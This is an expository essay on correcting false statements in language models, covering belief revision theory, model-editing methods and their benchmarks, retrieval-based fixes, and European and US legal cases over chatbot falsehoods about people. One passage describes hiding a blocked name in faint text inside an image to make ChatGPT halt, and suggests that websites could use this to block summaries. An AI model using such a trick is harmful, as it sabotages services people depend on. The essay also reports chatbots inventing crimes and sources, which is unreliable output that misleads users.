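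Later the reader learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. This should not restore the reader's belief in the son and the daughter, since those details came from a novel. AGM's most disputed postulate, Recovery, implies that it would. Under Recovery, giving up a belief and then adding it again restores every belief that was lost with it. A developer who deletes a discredited source should not want later, true information on the same subject to revive the source's details.

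Silence may also be better when a mistake could do serious harm. If two documents give different maximum doses of a medicine and nobody has established which is right, a user is safer with no number than with a guess. Silence may also be better than invented statements about obscure people, since there may be no document that gives the correct information.

Even in these cases the model can usually say something true, such as that the book is a novel, that the sources disagree, or that it has found no evidence. Adding such a statement about the evidence, $e$, after deleting $p$ gives $(K\div p)+e$ rather than $K\div p$ alone. Some critics of AGM similarly argue that people rarely give up a belief without a reason, and that the reason belongs in the new set. Deletion alone seems right only when the explanation would itself do damage. If a model told every user that there is no evidence for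 the fraud accusations against Dorian, many would hear of the accusations for the first time, so it should probably say so only when someone asks.

AGM also assumes that new information is always right. A developer who receives correction requests can't assume this, because a company might ask for a "correction" of an accurate report about its pollution. Later theories drop this assumption. In *credibility-limited revision*, for instance, a sentence that counts as credible leads to ordinary revision, and any other sentence leaves $K$ unchanged.

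### Why rational revision is hard to define for a language model

Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with applying this theory to language models, several of which concern what the right result of an edit would be. For example, if a developer tells a model that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the model has little reason to prefer any one of the many other places the prime minister might live. Most edits that only say a claim is false leave several possibilities open, and there is no agreed method for deciding how probable the model should consider each.

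The right conclusion to draw from new evidence also depends on what someone already believes. Suppose every raven you have seen is black and only one object in the world remains unseen. If that object is a green apple, you can be certain that all ravens are black. If millions of objects remain unseen, the apple is almost no evidence that they are. A tester therefore has to know a model's other beliefs to judge whether it has drawn the right conclusion from an edit, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing research that had checked them.

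A model may not have one set of beliefs to revise. Its training text comes from many authors who disagree, and some researchers think the model imitates whichever author fits the context. If so, an edit might change what the model writes in the style of an encyclopedia but not what it writes in the style of a forum post. Later training that rewards truthful answers pushes models towards a single view, but nobody knows how far.

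Uncertainty raises a similar problem. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80% sure", and editing the probability may not change what it writes. Finally, ordinary training teaches a model to predict text from a fixed collection, which does not require it to work out what new information implies. Hase and colleagues doubt that editing, when it is just a few more steps of the same training, would produce a rational revision.

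### How model editing works

Much of today's editing research descends from ROME, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test where a model stores facts. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and ran it three times on statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the normal run. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

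Most of this effect came from the *feed-forward* part of the layer, which processes each token separately. Its first matrix turns the input into a list of numbers, the *key vector* $k$. A second matrix $W$ turns the key into the *value vector* $v=Wk$, which the network uses later. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory in which the key represents the subject and the value encodes the information retrieved about it.

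To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, they first compute the key $k_*$ by running the model on the name after 50 different random openings and averaging the results. They then search for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it. The search includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally they change $W$ to a new matrix $\hat W$:

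$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The term $v_*-Wk_*$ is the difference between the value the layer should produce and the one it produces now. $C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia, and using $C^{-1}$ makes the change affect those keys less. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The added matrix is one column of numbers times one row, so it has rank one.

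The calculation is easy to follow by hand when each vector has only two numbers. Let $k_*=(1,0)$, let the current value be $(2,1)$ and the desired one $(0,3)$, and ignore $C$ by setting it to the identity matrix. The gap between the two values is $(-2,2)$. After the edit, the key $(1,0)$ produces $(0,3)$. A subject with the key $(0,1)$ is unaffected, because its key is orthogonal to $k_*$. But a subject with the similar key $(0.8,0.6)$ has its value shifted by 0.8 times the gap, even though the edit was not meant to change it.

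Meng and colleagues tested their editing method, ROME, by inserting thousands of false statements, one at a time, each into a fresh copy of the original model. On GPT-2 XL, the edit succeeded almost every time with the original wording and 96.4% of the time with a paraphrase. An edit counted as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, so the model might still have written something else. They presented ROME as a tool for studying models, not as a practical way to update them.

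### The facts that should change with an edit

To change a model's answer from Biden to Trump, an editing method receives the subject "United States", the relation "president" and the new answer "Donald Trump". If the model was out of date, this single edit is not enough, because a proper correction would also have to change several other answers and leave some alone.

| Question | Outdated model | After a proper correction |
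|---|---|---|
| Who is president of the United States? | Joe Biden | Donald Trump |
| What office does Donald Trump hold? | None | President |
| What office does Joe Biden hold? | President | None |
| Who is vice-president? | Kamala Harris | JD Vance |
| Which party does the president belong to? | Democratic | Republican |
| Who was president in June 2023? | Joe Biden | Joe Biden |
| Where was Joe Biden born? | Scranton | Scranton |

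ROME takes its key from "United States". A question about Donald Trump's office has a different subject, and therefore a different key, so the edit barely changes the answer. Meng and colleagues found that such associations run in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" each need a separate edit. The question about the vice-president has the right key, but ROME searched only for a value $v_*$ that produces the right president. The request also doesn't include the date from which the new answer holds, so the edit could spoil the answer about 2023.

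Editing a fact in a model may also cause it to generate false claims related to that fact. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL produced text saying that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. These claims fit the edit but have no basis in any document. Correcting one falsehood this way may therefore introduce others that nobody has thought to check.

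Hase and colleagues measured the problem in an artificial world where they could calculate the right answers. They wrote a collection of 204 million tokens about people and things from Wikidata, a public database, with built-in links such as the one between where people studied and what they do for a living. They trained a small language model on it from scratch and gave the same data to a Bayesian model, a statistical program that updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory. For a person's occupation $o_d$, given their possible places of education $o_u$, the Bayesian model computes

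$$p(o_d)=\sum_{o_u}p(o_d\mid o_u)\,p(o_u)$$

As an invented example, suppose that after an edit a model assigns a 95% probability to a woman having studied at a new university and 5% to her old one. If 40% of the new university's graduates and 2% of the old one's are politicians, the model should assign a probability of $0.95\times0.4+0.05\times0.02$, or about 38%, to her being a politician.

The language model that Hase and colleagues edited gave the new answer to the edited question every time. When the edit should also have changed the answer to a question about a linked fact, the model answered correctly in 1% of cases. Learning a new statement did not even make it assign a higher probability to the same statement followed by "is true". They caution that the model, with 83 million parameters, lacked basic logical abilities that larger models have, so the 1% figure probably underestimates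 how well current models would do.

### Editing under realistic questions

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) conclude that reports of editing success in the high nineties depended heavily on how researchers asked the questions. They collected 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets, picked those that a model had answered wrongly, and used six editing methods to correct those answers. Edited versions of Llama 2 7B then answered an average of 38.5% of the questions correctly, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

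Much of the difference came from *teacher forcing*, a testing method that gives the model the correct answer along with the question. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the model then predicts each token of the answer separately, without relying on its own earlier predictions. For example, the question might be whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer Horacio Coppola. A model that would have begun with the wrong first name still sees "Horacio" before it predicts the next word, so it can earn credit for "Coppola". In real use, it would continue from the wrong first name and be less likely to produce "Coppola".

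The usual tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B stop by itself, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% on questions without instructions, and from 78.3% to 55.6% when ordinary instructions came first. Many edited models gave the right answer and then kept writing. One kept repeating the name of the physicist Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, and others contradicted themselves.

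In practice, models need new corrections over time, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. The results for Llama 3 8B show both problems. MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts at once, and FT-M trains the model further on the new answer. GRACE and WISE store the edits in added components and leave the original parameters unchanged.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test |
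|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |

Of the methods compared here, ROME is the best for a single correction but almost useless after a thousand. In a smaller experiment with five batches of 20 edits, each new batch undid part of the earlier edits, and later batches were also less effective when first applied.

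### Thousands of edits in a row

Methods from 2026 last much longer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, start from the observation that MEMIT can handle 10,000 edits if it makes them all at once but fails within 2,000 if it makes them one by one. AlphaEdit, a later method that tries to change $W$ only in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, fails by then too. When all the edits come together, the method looks for the change $\Delta$ to the original matrix $W_0$ that minimises

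$$\lambda_1\lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_{\text{new}}-V_{\text{new}}\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_0-V_0\rVert^2$$

The first term is large if the edited facts still produce the wrong values, and the second if the model's existing knowledge has shifted. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between them. A method that makes the edits one by one solves a new problem each time, starting from a matrix that earlier edits have changed. Liu and colleagues show that in the worst case the size of the parameters can then grow in proportion to the number of edits. If the method also protects earlier edits, the growth is at most logarithmic. Their own update keeps a running summary of all the keys so far, so each step produces the same matrix as solving for all the edits together, and the size of the parameters stays below a fixed limit. The equivalence is exact only if the edits to different layers don't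 affect each other.

They tested it on Qwen3 8B with 10,000 successive edits. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of false statements, the model still preferred the new answer for 91.3% of the original prompts, but for only 49.0% of paraphrases. Locality, the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same, was 8.8%. On ZsRE, a set of more ordinary questions, the three figures were 90.9%, 84.5% and 37.2%.

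Locality was already only 11.3% on CounterFact after 1,000 edits, so the long series of edits is not the main reason it is low. The test may be part of the reason. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* reports that an unedited Llama 3 8B scored 35.7% on about half of a similar set of questions and zero on the rest by one measure of accuracy, but 97.6% and 81.2% by another. The model of Liu and colleagues also lost little general ability, scoring 72.5% on the MMLU exam after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000. So the edits last and the model still works, but a user who words a question differently may well get the old answer.

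*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) tested this with free answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit scored 91.2% under teacher forcing but 60.4% when the model had to write the answer on its own. The paper's own method, GLIME, scored 93.7% and 83.0%. It trains on each new fact together with a few earlier edits and with pairs of better and worse replies on other subjects, which preserve the model's general behaviour. GLIME scored 80.0% on paraphrases. But when a question required combining an edited fact with another one, such as which party the president belongs to, GLIME was right only 18.4% of the time and AlphaEdit 7.9%. These models are larger than the one Hase and colleagues trained, and linked facts are still the weakest point.

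Other papers from 2026 also report that long series of edits no longer have to ruin a model. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that several methods keep working over many edits because they share a normalisation step, and that they collapse at once without it. In selected cases, *HiEdit* (2026), which edits different layers for different facts, still gave correct answers from both early and recent edits after 20,000 edits. Making several corrections about the same subject seems to be harder, which matters for someone like Dorian, about whom a model may have many things wrong. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), the proposed method's overall score for following instructions on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

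Teaching linked facts along with the correction may be a more promising approach. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) presents new facts inside stories and trains the model on questions that take several steps to answer. Over five successive batches of edits, the earlier ones faded only modestly. But the developer has to write or generate material about the consequences of each correction, and deciding what those consequences are is still difficult.

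### Correcting the documents instead

With retrieval, a developer can correct a document without changing the model's parameters, so answers to unrelated questions stay the same. If the document store contains a page that names Biden as the current president, the developer replaces it with one that includes a date and a source, which the model can repeat to the user.

Yang and colleagues did not test methods of this kind but acknowledge that such methods may answer questions better. Hase and colleagues mention an earlier critique by Pinter and Elhadad, who recommended updating document stores instead of editing models. The argument for retrieval is strong for facts that change often, such as office-holders, prices and addresses, because a developer can update a page every day without degrading the model.

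A correction in a document store only works if the system finds it. If a patient asks about booking a check-up, the search may not return the page about the dentist's licence. GRACE has a similar weakness, although it stores small changes to the network instead of documents, because it applies an edit only when a question is close enough to one it has stored. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it left unrelated answers intact after 1,000 edits, but placing instructions before the question cut its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even under teacher forcing.

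The store can itself be out of date. A page from 2023 that says "Biden is president" matches the question "Who is president?" about as well as a page from 2026 does. If the system returns only the old page, a model that learned the right answer in training may give the wrong one. If it returns both, the model has to choose, and Hase and colleagues cite research in which models answering from retrieved documents often relied on poor signs of trustworthiness. It therefore seems safer for the search program to use the pages' dates, so that a question about the present brings up current pages and a question about 2023 brings up old ones. The same applies to old medical guidance, such as the kidney-function formula that adjusted for race, which also raises a question of discrimination.

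Retracted papers are a harder case than outdated pages. Suppose a paper reports a trial in which a drug shortened an illness, and the journal retracts it because somebody made up the data. The retraction does not show that the drug fails, so the model should give up the claim without adopting its opposite, and tell users that the paper has been retracted. Model editing is poorly suited to this because methods like ROME need a new answer to put in, and here there isn't one. A retrieval system can do it if it returns the retraction notice with the paper. If the notice is a separate document, a search for the drug's effects may well return only the paper.

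Reviews, news articles and the system's own summaries will have repeated the finding in the meantime. In the 1970s, computer scientists worked on a version of this problem with *truth maintenance systems*, databases that record which statements depend on which others. When one statement is withdrawn, such a database also withdraws any that depended on it alone. A developer can keep such records for a document store and use them to find every summary that relied on the retracted trial. A model's parameters contain no such records, so a model that learned the finding from a dozen articles may keep repeating it when the search returns nothing.

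## What can a person demand when a model says something false about them?

A false statement about a living person, even a harmless one such as a wrong date of birth, can give that person a legal claim in the EU because the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate. If the statement also damages the person's reputation, defamation law may apply. German courts protect companies under similar rules.

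### The right to accurate data

The GDPR's accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), requires a company that decides why and how to use personal data to keep the data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Whether data counts as inaccurate depends partly on what the company uses it for. Article 16 gives people the right to have the company correct false data about them and complete data that is missing something important, for instance by adding a statement. They don't have to show that anyone believed the false data or that the company was careless.

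Because Article 5 allows erasure as well as rectification, a company can sometimes comply by deleting the data and having the model give no answer. Correction still fits the complaint better, since giving no answer would not clear someone like the dentist. Or suppose a model's answer correctly states that a man stood trial for fraud but omits his acquittal. Article 16 lets him ask for the acquittal to be added, and users will learn of it only if the model still answers questions about him.

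In 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT gave inaccurate answers. In April it set conditions for lifting the ban. One was that OpenAI provide a tool for correcting false statements about people, or for erasing those statements if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI offered erasure and told the authority that it could not yet make corrections.

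### A wrong date of birth

A year later OpenAI refused even to erase the false information, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024). The privacy group noyb had filed a complaint with the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Fortune (2024) identified him as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. OpenAI said it could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. It also did not disclose what data it held on him or where the data came from, although Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to know.

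OpenAI explained its difficulty in more detail in a separate case, described in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025). A complainant in the Netherlands wanted a copy of all their personal data in OpenAI's training data. OpenAI replied that it does not link the training data to particular identities and has no index for looking people up. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but had not found the complainant's. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs. The commission treated the matter as settled because the complainant did not respond to its last message.

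A filter of this kind could stop a future model from memorising an address, but not from guessing a date of birth, because a guess has no training document to filter out. OpenAI could have tried to edit the model, with the usual risk that a differently worded question would bring back the old answer. But noyb's criticism, that ChatGPT kept guessing instead of telling users it did not have the date, pointed to an easier solution. A developer can train a model to answer accurately, "I don't know when he was born", without supplying the true date or blocking everything else about Schrems.

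No regulator has decided whether OpenAI's refusal was lawful. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May 2024 and concluded in September that it was not solely responsible for the case. By January 2025 the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish commission, which is responsible because OpenAI's main European establishment is in Ireland. noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the complaint as pending in late October 2026.

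### A murder that never happened

The other complaint concerns a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or attracted public attention, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but some details of the story were accurate. He has three sons and comes from Trondheim, the town in the story, and the age gap was close to the real one. Holmen told the BBC that some people think "there is no smoke without fire", and that he was most scared that somebody might believe the answer (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

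When Holmen complained, OpenAI sent him a standard reply. It later told the BBC that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT. noyb accepted that the newer version might be less likely to repeat the error because it could search the web. In March 2025 noyb nevertheless asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) so that it would give accurate results about Holmen. It also asked the authority to restrict the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

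A correct biography of Holmen, with his home town and the number of his children, would satisfy the accuracy principle, but he might object to it on privacy grounds, since a private person may not want a chatbot to tell strangers about his family. The best correction for him is probably a statement that the model has no reliable information about him. OpenAI could later train the model to give this answer about obscure people in general, so it would not have to make a separate edit for each person who complains.

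Norway's authority passed the case to Ireland, and Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that it was still there in October 2026. In late November noyb listed the case as pending, and the latest entry in noyb's log was an update from the Irish commission in June 2025. Twenty months after the complaint, no authority had ordered anything to be corrected, deleted or restricted.

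### Is an invented statement personal data?

Both complaints depend on the assumption that a false statement made up by a model is personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If it isn't, Articles 5 and 16 don't apply. According to Jansen, whether the statement is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual.

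There is a good argument that invented statements usually count as personal data. The definition does not mention truth, and a right to correct inaccurate data would be pointless if the definition excluded false data. The EU's highest court ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that personal data includes opinions and assessments if they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the stricter rules for sensitive data apply whether or not the information is correct. It also seems irrelevant that no document contained the falsehood. If a clerk at a credit agency invents a debt and enters it in someone's file, that person can still have the entry corrected.

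The opposing argument is that a model's false statement about a person may be more like fiction than a record of that person. A novelist who happens to give a murderer a real man's name has not recorded anything about him, and a model that has learned nothing about a person may do something similar when it puts the name from a user's question into a plausible story. There is also no stored sentence to correct, because the model only assigns probabilities to possible words and might produce a different story next time. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in December 2024, however, that a model trained on personal data is not automatically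 anonymous and that authorities have to examine each case.

In Holmen's case, the first argument is more convincing. About 4% of Norwegians live in Trondheim, and few of them are men with exactly three sons, so the story is unlikely to have matched his life by chance. Even if it did, he had asked a factual question and received what looked like a factual answer, so Jansen's test gives the same result. The result might differ if a user had asked for a crime story and given the villain a neighbour's name. But showing that the answer is personal data does not show that the model's parameters contain any. A demand that OpenAI stop giving the answer therefore has a firmer legal basis than a demand that it change the parameters.

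OpenAI warns users that its output may not accurately reflect real people. In a May 2024 report, the board's ChatGPT taskforce said that users were likely to take ChatGPT's statements about people as accurate, and that such warnings were helpful but not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. On this view, a developer has to do something about the false answers themselves.

### German courts and the provider's own statements

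The GDPR protects only living people, so an association or a company has to rely on other law. In Germany it can invoke its right of personality, which protects its reputation, and ask a court to forbid the defendant to repeat a false statement. The court can do this without finding the defendant at fault.

Campact, a campaigning association, used this right against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*. In August 2025 Grok's account on X answered a user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding, including the claim that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to produce evidence that it was true, but produced none. The regional court, LG Hamburg (2025), held that xAI was responsible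 even though an AI had written the post. It reasoned that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts, and that xAI had made the statements its own by presenting them on its account. The court issued an interim injunction against repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It did not order xAI to publish a correction or pay damages.

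A case before a Munich court in May 2026 was harder because it involved a search engine. When someone typed the name of a publishing house into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Above the search results, an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, then said that the publisher was known for dubious practices and advised customers on what to do. The overview had confused the publisher and a related company with other businesses. Its leading source was a law firm's article that mentioned neither company.

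German law normally treats a search engine as an indirect contributor to false statements on the pages it lists, so it is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Google argued that this rule should also cover its AI overviews, but LG München I (2026) held it directly liable. The court reasoned that the overview contained an evaluation of the search results in its own words and structure, along with claims that none of the linked pages made. Google could have checked the overview against those pages without contacting anyone. The court also thought that people can use the internet perfectly well without AI summaries, so the summaries did not need the special protection that search engines enjoy.

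Google objected that users could follow the links and check. The court compared the summaries to a newspaper's front page, where the publisher is liable for a false headline even if readers could learn the truth from the article inside. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. And if Google were not liable, the publishers might have nobody to sue, since the statements did not appear on the websites it linked to. This last argument seems especially strong for invented statements, because when an overview accurately repeats a falsehood from a website, the injured company can at least pursue the website.

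The court forbade Google to repeat most of the statements the publishers had complained about, again with fines of up to €250,000 per breach. By then Google's overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. Google argued that there was no danger of repetition because the old text could no longer appear. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the court rejected this argument because the system is a black box and might generate something similar again.

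An injunction forbids the false claims but lets Google choose how to stop them. Google can correct the overview, or show none when people search for the publisher. The court proposed comparing the overview with its source pages, which would catch invented connections between companies but miss false claims that the source pages themselves make. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

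SKW Schwarz also describes a trademark case that a Berlin court decided differently four days after the Munich judgment. AI Overviews had mentioned a company's perfumes and linked to sellers of cheaper imitations. The court found that Google had not used the trademarks for its own business, partly because the texts stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one. The rulings are compatible because the Berlin case was not about falsehood. Together they suggest that a provider is safer when its summary adds nothing to the sources.

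### Defamation claims in the United States

American plaintiffs have had less success, largely because they have to prove more. They must normally show that the defendant was at least negligent. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

*Walters v. OpenAI* began after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and got a false claim that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The journalist soon found that this was wrong and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial and ordered no remedy. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and the signs that it could not read the document. The European taskforce,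 by contrast, considered such warnings insufficient. The court also found neither negligence nor actual malice. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had not asked OpenAI for a correction.

A plaintiff with better facts could still succeed under this decision. If a model repeats a false statement after someone has reported it to the developer, that person can argue that the developer knew it was false. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, brought such a claim against Meta in April 2025, saying that its chatbot kept linking him to the January 6 attack on the US Capitol after he had complained. They settled in August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview that wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing it. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts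 as a result, a kind of loss that Walters could not show.

Other disputes never reach a decision about the statement. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. In October 2024 a federal court sent the case to private arbitration.

### Blocking a person's name

Developers can also stop a false statement without waiting for a court, by blocking the name of the person it concerns. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found that other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, about whom ChatGPT had earlier made false statements. It had said that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery. It had also said that Turley, an American law professor,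 had been accused of sexual harassment, and had cited a newspaper article that did not exist.

The block was a form of suppression, because it filtered the output. The models still produced the names for programmers who used them through OpenAI's developer interface. Within ChatGPT, the filter stopped the false statements but also true ones, such as that Hood had helped to expose the bribery. This is a poor substitute for a correction when someone's complaint is that people might think he was a criminal.

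The filter also affected people who had never complained. It matched the letters of a name, whoever the name belonged to, so a teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood could not have ChatGPT sort a class list. Ars Technica reported in December 2024 that people could also use the filter to disrupt ChatGPT on purpose. Riley Goodside, who studies how prompts affect language models, hid the name "David Mayer" in faint letters in a picture, and ChatGPT stopped working when it tried to read the picture. A website could presumably use the same trick to keep ChatGPT from summarising its pages.

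OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and it lifted the block within days. It did not publicly explain its other name blocks. OpenAI had described this kind of filter fairly accurately when it told Schrems that it could block his date of birth only by blocking everything else about him too.

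## When is an answer discriminatory, and what should be changed?

People call a model biased for at least four reasons, and only some of them involve a false statement. Suppose a landlord in Lviv, in western Ukraine, asks a model to help choose a tenant, and one applicant is a woman who fled the east of the country.

The model might say that displaced people share the blame for the war. This is a *false generalisation* about a group. It is wrong in any context, so it needs a correction, like any other falsehood.

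The model might instead rank the woman lower because displaced tenants in the city fall behind on rent more often than others. Even if that statistic is accurate, because many displaced people lost their jobs when they fled, the model is applying it to an individual who may never have missed a payment. A charity could use the same statistic to plan rent support, so the problem is how the model uses it.

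Or the model gives no ranking, but everything it says about displaced tenants concerns arrears, damage and quarrels with neighbours. Each statement is true, but the model leaves out that most of these tenants pay on time. The fault in such a *slanted selection* lies in the answer as a whole. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) cites a study showing that local Ukrainian news sites from 2014 to 2018 tended to portray people displaced from the Donbas region as passive victims who depended on aid. Deleting such articles from the training data would leave a model with less information about these people, when it needs more. Unlearning can only remove information, as Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) point out in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, so it does not help when a bias comes from missing data.

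Finally, the model might give the woman's application 6 points out of 10 without mentioning displacement, and give 8 to an otherwise identical application from someone born in Lviv. This is *different treatment of otherwise identical people*. Neither answer contains anything objectionable, so the landlord would have to compare the two to notice the fault. The fault again lies in how the model uses what it knows.

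Makovska and colleagues define a stereotype as an association between a group and an attribute that people apply to its members regardless of their individual circumstances. Their definition deliberately includes associations that are statistically true. A landlord who turns the woman away because of accurate arrears figures for her group is therefore stereotyping her. Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything wrong with such a belief when the evidence supports it.

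### Can a well-supported belief wrong someone?

Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, starts with an exercise from a manual for CIA analysts. A pilot reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked an American plane. In tests, the pilot identified fighters correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and only 15% are Cambodian. The probability that the attacker really was Cambodian is

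$$\frac{0.8\times0.15}{0.8\times0.15+0.2\times0.85}=\frac{0.12}{0.29}\approx 41\%$$

Most people guess well over 50% because they pay too little attention to the *base rate*, which is how common each kind of plane is. This is a standard mistake in reasoning.

Gendler then turns to the historian John Hope Franklin, who gave a dinner in 1995 at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he had been the first Black member. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. She had not neglected the base rate, since nearly all the club's attendants were Black and very few of its members were, but she had still clearly done something wrong.

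According to Gendler, people who reject the racial categories that structure their society face a dilemma. If they fail to take in information about base rates, their beliefs are less accurate. If they take it in, they must use mental effort to control the associations that come with it. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, a philosophy paper that proposes a solution, quotes Gendler's "sad conclusion" that such a society seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

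The Cosmos Club is a weaker example of this than it seems, because Franklin was wearing a suit and all the attendants were in uniform. Suppose 19 of the 20 Black men in the building are attendants, one attendant in a hundred wears a suit, and members always do. Before the woman looks at Franklin's clothes, the probability that he is an attendant is 95%. Once she sees the suit, it drops to $0.19/(0.19+1)$, or about 16%. Someone who reasoned well from all the evidence would not have given him the coat check. Better evidence about the individual often removes the conflict.

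Sometimes there is no such evidence. In Basu's *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, a waiter called Spencer cites studies in which Black diners tip less on average than white diners, and expects a Black diner at his table to tip badly. Basu assumes, for the sake of argument, that Spencer has read the studies correctly and bears nobody any ill will. Basu argues that the belief itself can wrong the diner, even if Spencer's service is no worse, because people care about what others believe of them as well as how others treat them.

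This seems to require Spencer to believe something other than what his evidence supports. Basu (2019), in *Radical moral encroachment*, tries to avoid that result by arguing that a belief needs more evidence when more is morally at stake. Evidence that makes something 80% likely might justify a belief about the weather but not a degrading belief about a stranger. If Spencer's averages fall short of the higher standard, his belief is unjustified as well as wrong, so morality and rationality no longer conflict.

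Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, reply that a belief cannot in itself wrong anyone. In one example, a recovering drinker comes home smelling of wine that a colleague spilled, and the drinker's partner concludes that the drinking has started again. A higher standard of evidence does not fully explain why this conclusion hurts. If the partner formed no settled belief but went from 10% to 80% confident, the drinker would resent that for much the same reason, yet it is hard to argue that moral stakes should stop people from adjusting their confidence to the evidence. Enoch and Spectre think that beliefs have their own standard, and that the moral wrong lies in something related, such as a racist attitude, a failure to look for more evidence, or an action.

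Their example of changing confidence is especially relevant to language models, which calculate with probabilities throughout. Suppose a rule says that a model must not "believe" a displaced tenant will fall into arrears until the evidence is very strong. A slightly higher probability of arrears could still lower her score. But both sides accept that acting on a generalisation can wrong someone, which gives a developer a reason to change how the model scores tenants even if the rest of the dispute is unsettled.

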